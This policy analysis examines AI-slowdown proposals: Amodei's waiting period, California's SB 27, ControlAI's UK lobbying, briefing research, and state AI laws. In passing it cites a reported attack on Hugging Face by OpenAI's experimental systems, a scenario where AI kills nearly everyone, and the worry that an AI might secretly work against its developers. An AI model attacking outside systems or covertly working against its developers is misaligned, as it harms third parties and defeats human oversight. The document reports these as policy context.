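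The survey soon became out of date because OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. One of the survey's authors later wrote that events since then had created opportunities for new policy and that readers might notice odd omissions. Muehlhauser's account is also out of date. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies say that slower progress would be safer, and staff have signed an open letter asking for help with pacing. Much of the argument is now about how much to slow down and how to do it, although some of the president's advisers still reject the idea of slowing down at all.

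### Planning for a world like today's

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, suggested making strategic questions about AI easier by "nearcasting". A nearcaster assumes that key events, such as the development of transformative AI, happen in a world much like today's, and then works out what each person should do. For automated AI R&D in 2027, this means assuming that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still in the lead, that Donald Trump is president, and that the Congress elected in November 2026 is in office. The nearcaster can then look up who has which powers.

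The assumption will be wrong in some details, and the plan will need revising as those details change. Nearcasting hardly works for 2040, so it is mainly useful for short timelines.

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked what the plan was if AI could replace leading researchers by about 2027. He hadn't seen a detailed public one. He suggested that, at a minimum, developers had to protect their models from theft and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research wasn't secretly working against them. These are intermediate goals that still need to be turned into specific requests, because a security engineer, for example, needs to know which systems to lock down and by when.

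### Six conditions for a request

An advocate can check a draft request against six conditions:

1. A named decision-maker: "the government should slow AI down" gives nobody anything to do, but a committee chair can schedule a vote.
2. Existing authority: if the person doesn't yet have the power to grant the request, the first request should go to whoever can give it to them.
3. A date: without a vote, a consultation deadline or a planned release, a decision-maker can put off the request forever without refusing it.
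4. Usable text: staff can copy a clause into a bill or a company policy, and writing one reveals disagreements that a slogan hides.
5. A way to verify compliance: someone other than the person making the promise must be able to find out whether they kept it.
6. Value on several timelines: the action should still help, or at least do no harm, if advanced AI arrives earlier or later than the advocate expects.

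A request can be easy to grant and still achieve little. A politician who signs a public statement about AI risk, such as the one the campaign group ControlAI circulates, has done what the advocate asked, but the signature doesn't require any company to act differently. The advocate also needs to estimate how much the action would change.

### Testing the 60 to 90 day wait

Amodei's proposals became more specific over eleven weeks. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He suggested placing independent evaluators inside companies, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and coordinating with China. Anthropic could bring in independent evaluators on its own, and has since started to. The proposal to govern the pace did not yet specify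 what a law should require.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts:

- risk assessments each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally;
- mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk;
- evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee;
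- a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models;
- capability thresholds that companies may not cross without matching improvements in safety and security.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

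The waiting period is the part aimed most directly at automated AI R&D. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Congress has the authority to pass such a law. In September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called agreement on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year". The Democrats have since won both chambers, but they can't override a veto alone, so anyone making this request also has to persuade the president.

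Anthropic's framework was an outline that could not be used as legislative text. On December 7, Amodei said that staff had turned it into legislative language at the request of some congressional offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He hadn't read the result, but described it as less than a formal bill and said the team had gone beyond its task. Any such text will join several competing federal bills.

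A California bill from that week, State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, combines a waiting period with a cap on the share of a company's computing power that can go to frontier AI R&D, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). They support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors. Both rules would start on April 1, 2027, but the bill leaves the length of the wait and the size of the cap blank.

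The bill's drafters had to settle questions that an essay can leave open. Amodei's wait applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which a company and a regulator could argue about for months. SB 27 covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold is easier to check, but Lifland and colleagues worry that companies will do their research with models just under it, since better algorithms keep making small models more capable. Under the bill, the wait starts when a developer last changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During the wait, the developer may train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but not for frontier AI R&D.

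Under Amodei's outline, evaluators inside the companies would handle verification, and they would be well placed to notice if researchers were using a model too early. SB 27 would not require independent checks of developers' reports until October 2028, 18 months after the rules begin, and the regulator could not audit anyone before then.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends and links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

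| | Amodei's proposed federal law | Anthropic's own wait | California's SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Congress and the president | Anthropic's executives | California's legislature and governor |
| Existing authority | Yes, subject to a veto | Yes | Yes, unless Congress preempts it |
| Date | No start date until there is a bill | Applies to each new frontier model | April 1, 2027 |
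| Usable text | An outline and a staff draft | A short public commitment | A bill with key numbers blank |
| Verification | Evaluators inside companies | Evaluators already working with Anthropic | Independent checks from October 2028 |
| Length of wait | 60 to 90 days, extendable | 14 days | Not yet specified |

### How much time a wait would buy

Lifland (2026) estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. If the 60 to 90 day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI R&D by about two months and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's 14-day version applied throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. All of these are medians of very wide distributions.

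Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to study a later milestone, superintelligence. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and they conclude that the wait would not add that much time. Their result is not an independent check on Lifland's, since any error in the shared model would affect both.

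The wait delays research so little because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster (the figure is invented). Sixty days of work at the old speed would have taken 50 days with the new model, so the company loses ten days by waiting 60. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the company loses 30 days. This happens with every new model, so the total delay can exceed the length of a single wait. The company also loses more time when a new model speeds up research more, so the rule has its largest effect when progress is fastest.

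This makes its value depend partly on when AI R&D is automated. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts much earlier, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation is now May 2027. On that timeline, SB 27 would take effect only weeks before automation, even if California passed it unusually fast. If automation came in 2035, companies and regulators would have had years to practise, but a threshold written in 2026 would probably be out of date. Amodei's provision letting an agency lengthen the wait would help here if the agency could also change which models the rule covers.

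Anthropic also postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. This six-week delay is longer than the 14-day wait, but in Lifland's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay may still have been worthwhile because Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring. Amodei says the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

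### Objections from both sides

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies can afford to follow the rules and their smaller competitors can't. VandeHei and Allen report that he argued large labs could absorb the fixed costs, especially with a single family of models, but the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

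The charge applies to some of the proposals more than others. Risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators have large fixed costs, which take a bigger share of a small company's revenue. But a waiting period costs a company more when its new model is a bigger improvement, so the leaders would probably lose the most. Limiting the law to companies near the frontier would also protect most small firms. SB 27 does this by applying only to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past year.

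But exempting more companies to answer Sacks makes the wait easier to avoid. Lifland and colleagues point out that a startup could use a leading company's new model for AI R&D without waiting, and the results might then reach the leading company. Safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

Better drafting might not win Sacks over. In September, before any waiting period had been proposed, he told CBS News that the alarm about AI was becoming "a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)). He seems to doubt that the rules are needed, as well as how they are designed. Given Amodei's commercial interest, a sceptical legislator might reasonably want to hear the same request from someone who doesn't run an AI company, though that interest doesn't show that the rules are bad.

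Others think Amodei asks for far too little. Häggström had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

Lifland welcomes the 60- to 90-day waiting period but wants it to be longer, and prefers caps on computing power to Amodei's capability thresholds. Their larger disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. Lifland thinks it will take many years, longer than the US lead over China, so a slowdown in one country can't be enough. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get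 ahead. Someone who shares Lifland's view could still support the waiting period as practice, but would have to guard against legislators treating it as the whole solution.

### What happened to 103 recommendations

US government AI policy offers some evidence on how often officials carry out specific requests. In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, with 103 recommendations that federal agencies could plausibly act on soon. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the public record as of August 27, 2026. Agencies had completed seven recommendations (7%), partly implemented 54 (52%) and were still working on nine (9%). The Wilson Center could not verify the status of the other 33 (32%). Even if agencies had completed all 33, the total would be 40 (39%).

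This is a favourable case because the president's staff were addressing agencies that the president controls, while an outside advocate has to persuade people who may not want to help. But 13 months is a short time to build a power line, and partial progress on more than half of the recommendations is substantial.

Agencies did better on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document than on those that depended on construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. For example, the Commerce Department set up a programme to promote AI exports and received 78 applications, but had not publicly named any priority packages by the cutoff. Government evaluators published several assessments of Chinese AI models, but the public record doesn't yet show how other agencies use them. In biosecurity, the plan had requested enforcement for companies that make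 synthetic DNA, but the Wilson Center found no new government-wide rules that provided it.

The count also can't show what the plan caused. The Energy Department had identified 16 federal sites for data centres in April 2025, three months before the plan came out, so some of the later progress on those sites would probably have happened without the plan.

An agency could publish a rule requiring a waiting period for AI models, along with a reporting form, within months. Enforcing it would be harder, because finding out whether researchers were using a model on day 40 would take trained staff with access to the company's records, year after year. A sponsor who wanted the rule to work could ask for money and audit powers in the same bill, with the first independent check due soon after the rule takes effect.

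## Briefing legislators and officials

In a briefing, an advocate explains an issue to a decision-maker or their staff, usually before making a request. Companies and safety groups often hold such meetings, mostly in private, so outsiders seldom learn how many led to anything. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, is unusual in having published detailed figures on its UK campaign.

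Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, argues that countries won't make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence until their politicians understand the danger, and that most politicians don't yet know about it. The group therefore tries to meet everyone with a role in the democratic process, tell them about the risk, and ask them repeatedly to act.

### From first contact to a speech

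ControlAI began contacting UK lawmakers in December 2024, when it knew nobody in Parliament. About three people did this work, on a staff that ranged from 9 to 15. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author, describes five stages: cold contact, briefing, signature, public statement and parliamentary action.

By May 5, 2026, ControlAI's staff had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office, and 125 politicians had signed the campaign's statement. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign.

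That is a high rate for a stranger's request, but it only covers people who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more interested than their colleagues. It also leaves out everyone who signed by email or before their meeting. At a 48.5% rate, 160 meetings with one uncommitted politician each would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come some other way, unless many meetings included several politicians.

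ControlAI also gives members of the public tools for writing to their representatives. Its UK subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which led to 5 to 10 signatures, according to the evaluation. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with roughly one for every two uncommitted politicians briefed. The emails may also have made some politicians more willing to accept a meeting, which this comparison doesn't count.

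Fewer people reached the later stages. The briefings led to 20 public statements about extinction risk, according to the evaluation. One signatory, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, argued for regulating superintelligence in a comment piece for the website LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (Sobel, 2025). The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber, held two debates on the subject in January 2026. In a speech that month, one peer thanked ControlAI for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). This is better evidence of influence than most campaigns can offer, because a decision-maker named the group and described what it had done.

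### What the signatories agreed to

The four-sentence statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and supports the government "delivering on its promise" to regulate the most powerful AI.

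The signatories agreed that other people had warned of the risk of extinction, and that superintelligence would be a security threat. The evaluation goes further and describes them as recognising the risk of extinction themselves. The signatories didn't endorse a ban. The evaluation rates the request as demanding because politicians were putting their names to a somewhat controversial position on a technical subject. For Labour MPs, though, the only policy in the statement was one their own government had already promised.

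In September 2026, ControlAI asked MPs and peers to sign a harder request, a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence and to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. More than 70 signed, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). By May, 93 members of the Westminster Parliament had signed the earlier statement. The two lists may not overlap completely, but support doesn't seem to have collapsed when the request became more specific.

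### The "kill switch" amendment

In March 2026, Sobel proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI had helped draft the amendment, new clause 12 (NC12). It would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency.

*"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) sets three conditions for an emergency. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk. After ordering a shutdown, the minister would have seven days to report the reasons to Parliament. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and rehearse for emergencies, and operators could seek relief in the High Court if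 the government intervened to enforce these rules. The minister would also have to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI.

As drafted, NC12 covers AI systems that are available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services, so it would apparently exclude a model that a company is still testing internally. When Sobel defended the amendment in The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he cited the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental systems. NC12 might not have applied to a similar incident in a British data centre.

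Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members and an independent. Computer Weekly reported that the government didn't endorse it. On June 16, the Commons debated it with many other proposed changes to the bill, and Sobel spoke (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). MPs never voted on it. A Labour MP's record of the day lists votes on three other amendments, which all lost, the closest by 162 votes to 246 (Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). The bill passed without NC12.

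On the same day, a minister told the Lords that the government still preferred to let each sector's existing regulator handle AI risks (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The bill then moved to the Lords, where Sobel hoped peers would take up the amendment in the autumn. In a July debate, some parliamentarians had already complained of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). UK Parliament published a third list of amendments for the Lords committee on September 4, so peers still had time to revive the idea.

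### A bill to ban superintelligence

Four days later, Sobel introduced a separate bill that ControlAI had drafted. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in the UK, and create powers to monitor and restrict the work leading up to it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* adds that offenders could face large fines or prison, and that the government would have a duty to seek a global ban.

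Sobel introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP without a government post make a short speech for a new law. Parliament scheduled the second reading for November 13. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. Sobel acknowledged in July that his bill might not produce an international agreement by itself, but he expected it to make the government confront the threat.

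The government refused to back the ban, but Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. It had already publicly acknowledged the possibility of superintelligence in December 2025, when the minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that people had to take that possibility seriously despite considerable uncertainty (Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

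ControlAI's briefings may have contributed to the government's interest in narrower measures. The attack on Hugging Face less than two months earlier may also have contributed, and officials would have heard about it without any campaign. If the government legislates, a shutdown power similar to the one in NC12 would suggest that officials drew on the amendment even though it failed.

Like ControlAI, PauseAI UK did this work in Parliament. The group says it coordinated a letter from more than 60 British politicians about AI companies' safety commitments and helped organise a debate in December 2025 (PauseAI UK, 2026). Some politicians probably heard from both groups.

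### Was the campaign unusually fast?

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient. The authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclose all this, invite criticism, and publish enough numbers for anyone to redo the comparison.

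The headline rate of 94 signatories a year is based on 125 signatories over 16 months. But 32 of the 125 sit in the UK's devolved legislatures and can't vote on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill or on a national ban. Westminster alone has 93 signatories, or about 70 a year.

About half of those 93 are peers. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, counted only MPs, so the table leaves out peers to make the comparison fair. It also divides the number of MPs by the number of staff working on Parliament. The staff numbers are rough estimates from the evaluation.

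| Campaign | Signatories counted | Per year | Per year, per parliamentary staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, as reported | 125 | 94 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 70 | 23 |
| ControlAI, MPs only | about 47 | 35 | 12 |
| People's Pledge, MPs | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (climate), MPs and peers | 246 | 45 | 22–45 |
| Zero Hour, MPs only | 192 | 35 | 17–35 |
| The Big Ask (climate), MPs | 412 | 118 | 6–12 |

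ControlAI recruited members of both Houses faster than Zero Hour, the most similar campaign according to the evaluation. But it recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. It was more efficient than Zero Hour only if the devolved legislatures are counted.

The evaluation's percentages contain a similar error. It compares ControlAI's reach, given as 8.9% of all parliamentarians, with the 6.8% of local councillors who signed a pledge from the Palestine Solidarity Campaign. If 125 people are 8.9% of the total, the total is about 1,400, roughly the size of the Commons and Lords together. The devolved signatories therefore seem to be counted among the supporters but not in the total. With 93 signatories, the share falls to 6.6%.

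The campaigns also asked for different things. The Big Ask's MPs signed an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that commits them to almost nothing. The Conservative Environment Network only asked MPs to associate themselves with broad principles. Zero Hour's supporters had to back a particular bill, which is arguably a bigger commitment than ControlAI's statement. The signatures aren't directly comparable, so small differences in the table mean little.

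A young campaign also looks more productive than an old one because the most sympathetic politicians tend to sign first. ControlAI had already reported more than 110 UK supporters by January 2026, so it gained at most 15 more by early May, a pace of no more than about 60 a year, including the devolved legislatures. In July, Sobel still described the coalition as "over 125". The staff may have shifted their time to debates and amendments, but a funder shouldn't assume that another three advisers would bring in another 94 signatures a year.

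In ControlAI's favour, the comparison campaigns were well known and fairly successful, which makes the comparison a demanding one. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, early support from Boris Johnson, and a public that already favoured a referendum by 61%. ControlAI had none of these, yet it recruited dozens of MPs and peers to an unfamiliar cause with very few staff, which remains impressive after the corrections.

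The evaluation also recommends more funding, calling it likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, but the data don't support so strong a claim. The authors warn that signatures are not policy. The Big Ask got its climate bill into the government's legislative programme 18 months after launch, while ControlAI had no government bill or adopted amendment after a similar time. The authors also can't say how many signatories would have reached the same view anyway. They argue that ControlAI must have been the main cause because politicians have spoken out this strongly only in the UK. But the UK also hosted the first global summit on AI safety and set up the first government institute to test AI models, so its politicians had other reasons to speak out.

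Work in other countries should eventually make ControlAI's own contribution easier to judge. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, a team equivalent to slightly more than one full-time employee met 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 congressional offices. If the same method works in countries without Britain's head start, ControlAI's contribution will look larger.

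### The industry's 530 meetings

AI companies were talking to the government throughout this period. The same evaluation went through official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters about AI. ControlAI had about one. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, the industry had 314 meetings, or about five a week. The authors calculate that industry voices outnumbered all others there by 8.7 to 1. (That ratio implies about 36 meetings with everyone else, while another figure in the evaluation puts the number at 28. The imbalance is large either way.)

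These 530 meetings aren't directly comparable with ControlAI's 125 signatures. A signature is at least a small change in what a politician has publicly said, while a meeting shows only that a company had access to a minister, not that the minister agreed with it. Many of the meetings may also have been about investment or data centres and had nothing to do with safety rules.

Ministers write government bills and can usually get them through the Commons. Backbenchers and peers can sign statements, ask questions and propose amendments, but a government can easily let such a proposal drop, as NC12 shows. Persuading one minister may therefore achieve more than persuading many backbenchers. But backbenchers are easier for a small group to meet, and enough of them can eventually make an issue hard for ministers to ignore.

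The disclosures also show only part of each side's activity. Ministers publish their meetings but MPs don't, so nobody can count how often companies met the same backbenchers as ControlAI. Meetings with ministers' political advisers and informal conversations are also unrecorded. The 530 meetings were spread across more than 50 organisations whose interests sometimes conflict, so it is better to compare ControlAI's one meeting with their average of about ten.

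Still, it is fair to compare how often each side met ministers, and the gap is extremely large. A minister at the lead department heard from the industry several times a week and almost never from anyone whose main concern was the danger. This is weak evidence of undue influence, since ministers are supposed to meet the companies their policies affect. A safety group with limited staff might do well to ask a sympathetic former minister to arrange a few meetings with ministers.

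### Whether information changes what officials do

The UK campaign had no control group, so it can't show how much difference a briefing makes, but experiments can. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities that tested whether research findings affect what mayors believe and do.

In the first experiment, mayors were willing to give up something of value to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard the findings. They cared more about studies with large samples, but on average did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

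The second experiment tested whether mayors would act on research. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters.

That is a large effect for a little information, but the policy was very easy to adopt. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and have few opponents, and a mayor can order them without asking a legislature. A British backbencher briefed on superintelligence can't order anything, and the government and much of the industry may disagree with the advocate. The Brazilian result is more relevant to a request that one official can grant alone, such as adding a safety test to a department's purchasing rules.

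Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff studied AI policy directly in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). Together with an AI policy organisation, they emailed 7,355 US state legislators, randomly assigning each to receive a story about AI's effects on people, expert information, or a control message with neither. The story and the expert information both increased engagement compared with the control message, by about the same amount.

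Many people would have expected expertise to be more effective than a story on such a technical subject. The result is somewhat encouraging for a small group without famous scientists on its staff. But opening a link is a much smaller step than voting for a bill, and the experiment doesn't show whether a story would still be as effective if a lobbyist told a different one in the next meeting.

ControlAI could run a similar test with little extra effort. Three advisers can't meet every parliamentarian at once, so ControlAI could invite parliamentarians in random order and compare those already invited with those still waiting. The comparison would have to include those who declined the invitation, to avoid the bias in the 48.5% figure. Counting speeches, questions and votes as well as signatures would show whether the briefings affect anything besides whether parliamentarians sign.

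### Live demonstrations

Many briefings include a demonstration or exercise, because a description of what AI can do is easy to dismiss. In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a US Senate hearing with a recording of what sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned the voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Listeners needed no technical knowledge to see how someone might use this for fraud or propaganda.

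In a more alarming demonstration at the White House that spring, the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande brought officials a small box of test tubes, Bloomberg's Riley Griffin reported in 2024. The tubes contained ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled and released them correctly. An AI chatbot had helped Casagrande work out what to include.

Demonstrations like these prove that something is possible, which can convince an official who thought it was science fiction. They are much weaker evidence of how large a risk is, because the presenter chooses the most striking case and seldom shows the failed attempts. Casagrande was also an expert, and a novice with the same chatbot might have got stuck at the first step in the laboratory. An official could ask what the same person would have managed with a search engine, and how many attempts the demonstration took.

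Demonstrations also go out of date. A company may fix the weakness within weeks, so the advocate's demonstration no longer works. The model may also improve so much that last year's demonstration understates the danger.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants act out a crisis. One might play the US president, others a Chinese leader or the head of an AI company, and someone may play the AI systems. A facilitator describes the situation, the players say what they do, and the facilitator explains the consequences and moves the scenario forward in time. Officials who have only read about an AI race have to decide in the exercise, with little time and poor information, whether to slow down when a rival might not.

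*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* over four years. In these games, races between players tended to make the situation less stable, and the interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile.

The exercises may be most useful for revealing practical gaps. If a player running a government department wants to order a shutdown and nobody knows which law allows it, the department has found a problem it can work on the next day. The exercises are less useful for prediction, because the designers decide how fast AI improves and what each action achieves. Players who find that racing leads to disaster may be learning about the designers' assumptions. The lessons from *Intelligence Rising* are the facilitators' own observations, so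 they can't show whether players later made different decisions at work.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

A written scenario can reach far more people than a game. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as its AI systems take over more and more of its research. China steals one of its models, and the US government has to decide how closely to control the company. In one of the story's two endings, the race continues and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down long enough to build safer systems, but a small group ends up with enormous power. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing the scenario.

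In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Few advocates get their work to a vice president within two months of publishing it. But when they discussed slowing AI down, Vance worried that China would carry on if the United States paused. The scenario had presented the same race as a reason for caution. Vance's answer suggests that a reader can accept much of a scenario and still draw the opposite lesson about what to do.

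The date in the title of AI 2027 has caused difficulties. Its authors considered 2027 a plausible year, but when they published, some of them already expected the main events to come later. At the end of 2025, their updated model put full automation of coding a few years later than the original had. In 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier again, close to the original story's timeline.

Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, and the AI Futures Project has published its changes openly. But to an official who hears only the headline dates, the changes can look like guesswork. Someone briefed in January 2026 and again in the autumn would have heard two very different timetables from the same group. Briefers can help by giving a range of dates from the start and tying their request to an event that officials can observe. For example, a minister could agree to review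 the rules as soon as a company reports that AI does most of its research, whichever year that happens.

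## Drafting laws and building coalitions

If a briefing convinces a legislator that AI companies need rules, someone still has to write them and win support for them. Outside groups often do much of this work. They look for a legislator who will introduce a bill, give that legislator's staff a draft, recruit supporters, and advise on which provisions to give up in exchange for votes. Even if the bill passes, a governor or president can veto it.

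In California, an outside group that proposed a bill can be its official sponsor, so the state's records can show the group's role. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors of the state's frontier AI law.

Text drafted for one bill can reappear in others, even after a veto. In 2024, California's legislature passed a requirement that someone outside an AI company check its safety work, and the governor vetoed it. California's next bill became law without the requirement, but Illinois enacted a version in 2026. A bill in Congress now repeats much of the wording of Illinois's law, which it would override.

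### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols before training, install a way to shut the models down, and assess their risks. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and set up a Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance. According to Fortune (2024), an outside auditor would have checked each company every year, and companies would have reported safety incidents to the attorney general. Much of the tech industry criticised the bill as too burdensome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that AI rules had to rest on empirical evidence and be able to change with the technology.

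Newsom then appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Its June 2025 report did not endorse a particular bill, but recommended more transparency, incident reporting and stronger protection for whistleblowers. SB 53's sponsors matched four of the recommendations to parts of their bill. This made a second veto awkward, because Newsom would have been rejecting the advice of experts he had chosen.

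Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, while the experts were still working. The Senate passed an early version in May by 37 votes to 0. The Assembly then added the rules on what companies must disclose, and the Senate approved the final version by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill a year to the day after the veto. The bill took just under nine months from introduction to signing, based on the dates in Plural's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

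The new bill left out the annual audits, the shutdown mechanism, the ban on risky releases and the oversight board. It requires a company to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, but the state doesn't decide whether the framework is good enough.

SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and most of the duties fall on those that also earn over $500 million a year. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Their summaries of internal risk assessments are normally due every three months.

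Smaller provisions changed too. A letter from the Secure AI Project describes an earlier version in which the attorney general received the incident reports and could change by regulation which developers counted as large. In the final text, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. California will therefore need another law to cover companies that learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

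Almost 50 organisations supported SB 53, including the state's labour federation, the California Democratic Party and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. Eight business groups opposed it, among them the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a coalition of technology executives. Wiener had kept one popular idea from SB 1047, a public computing cluster called CalCompute for academics and startups. The University of California, which might host the cluster, supported the bill. It may have had other reasons, but a provision like this can attract groups with little interest in catastrophic risk.

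The sponsors also won over one of the companies they wanted to regulate. On September 8, three days after the last amendments, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law, but that powerful AI would be developed whether or not Washington had agreed on one.

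### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblyman Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. Like SB 1047, the bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

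Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against the RAISE Act. She signed it in December, but only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that replaced much of the text with California's. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, shorter than California's (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Legislators in both states had voted to ban unsafe releases, and in both the governor's veto power was enough to remove the ban.

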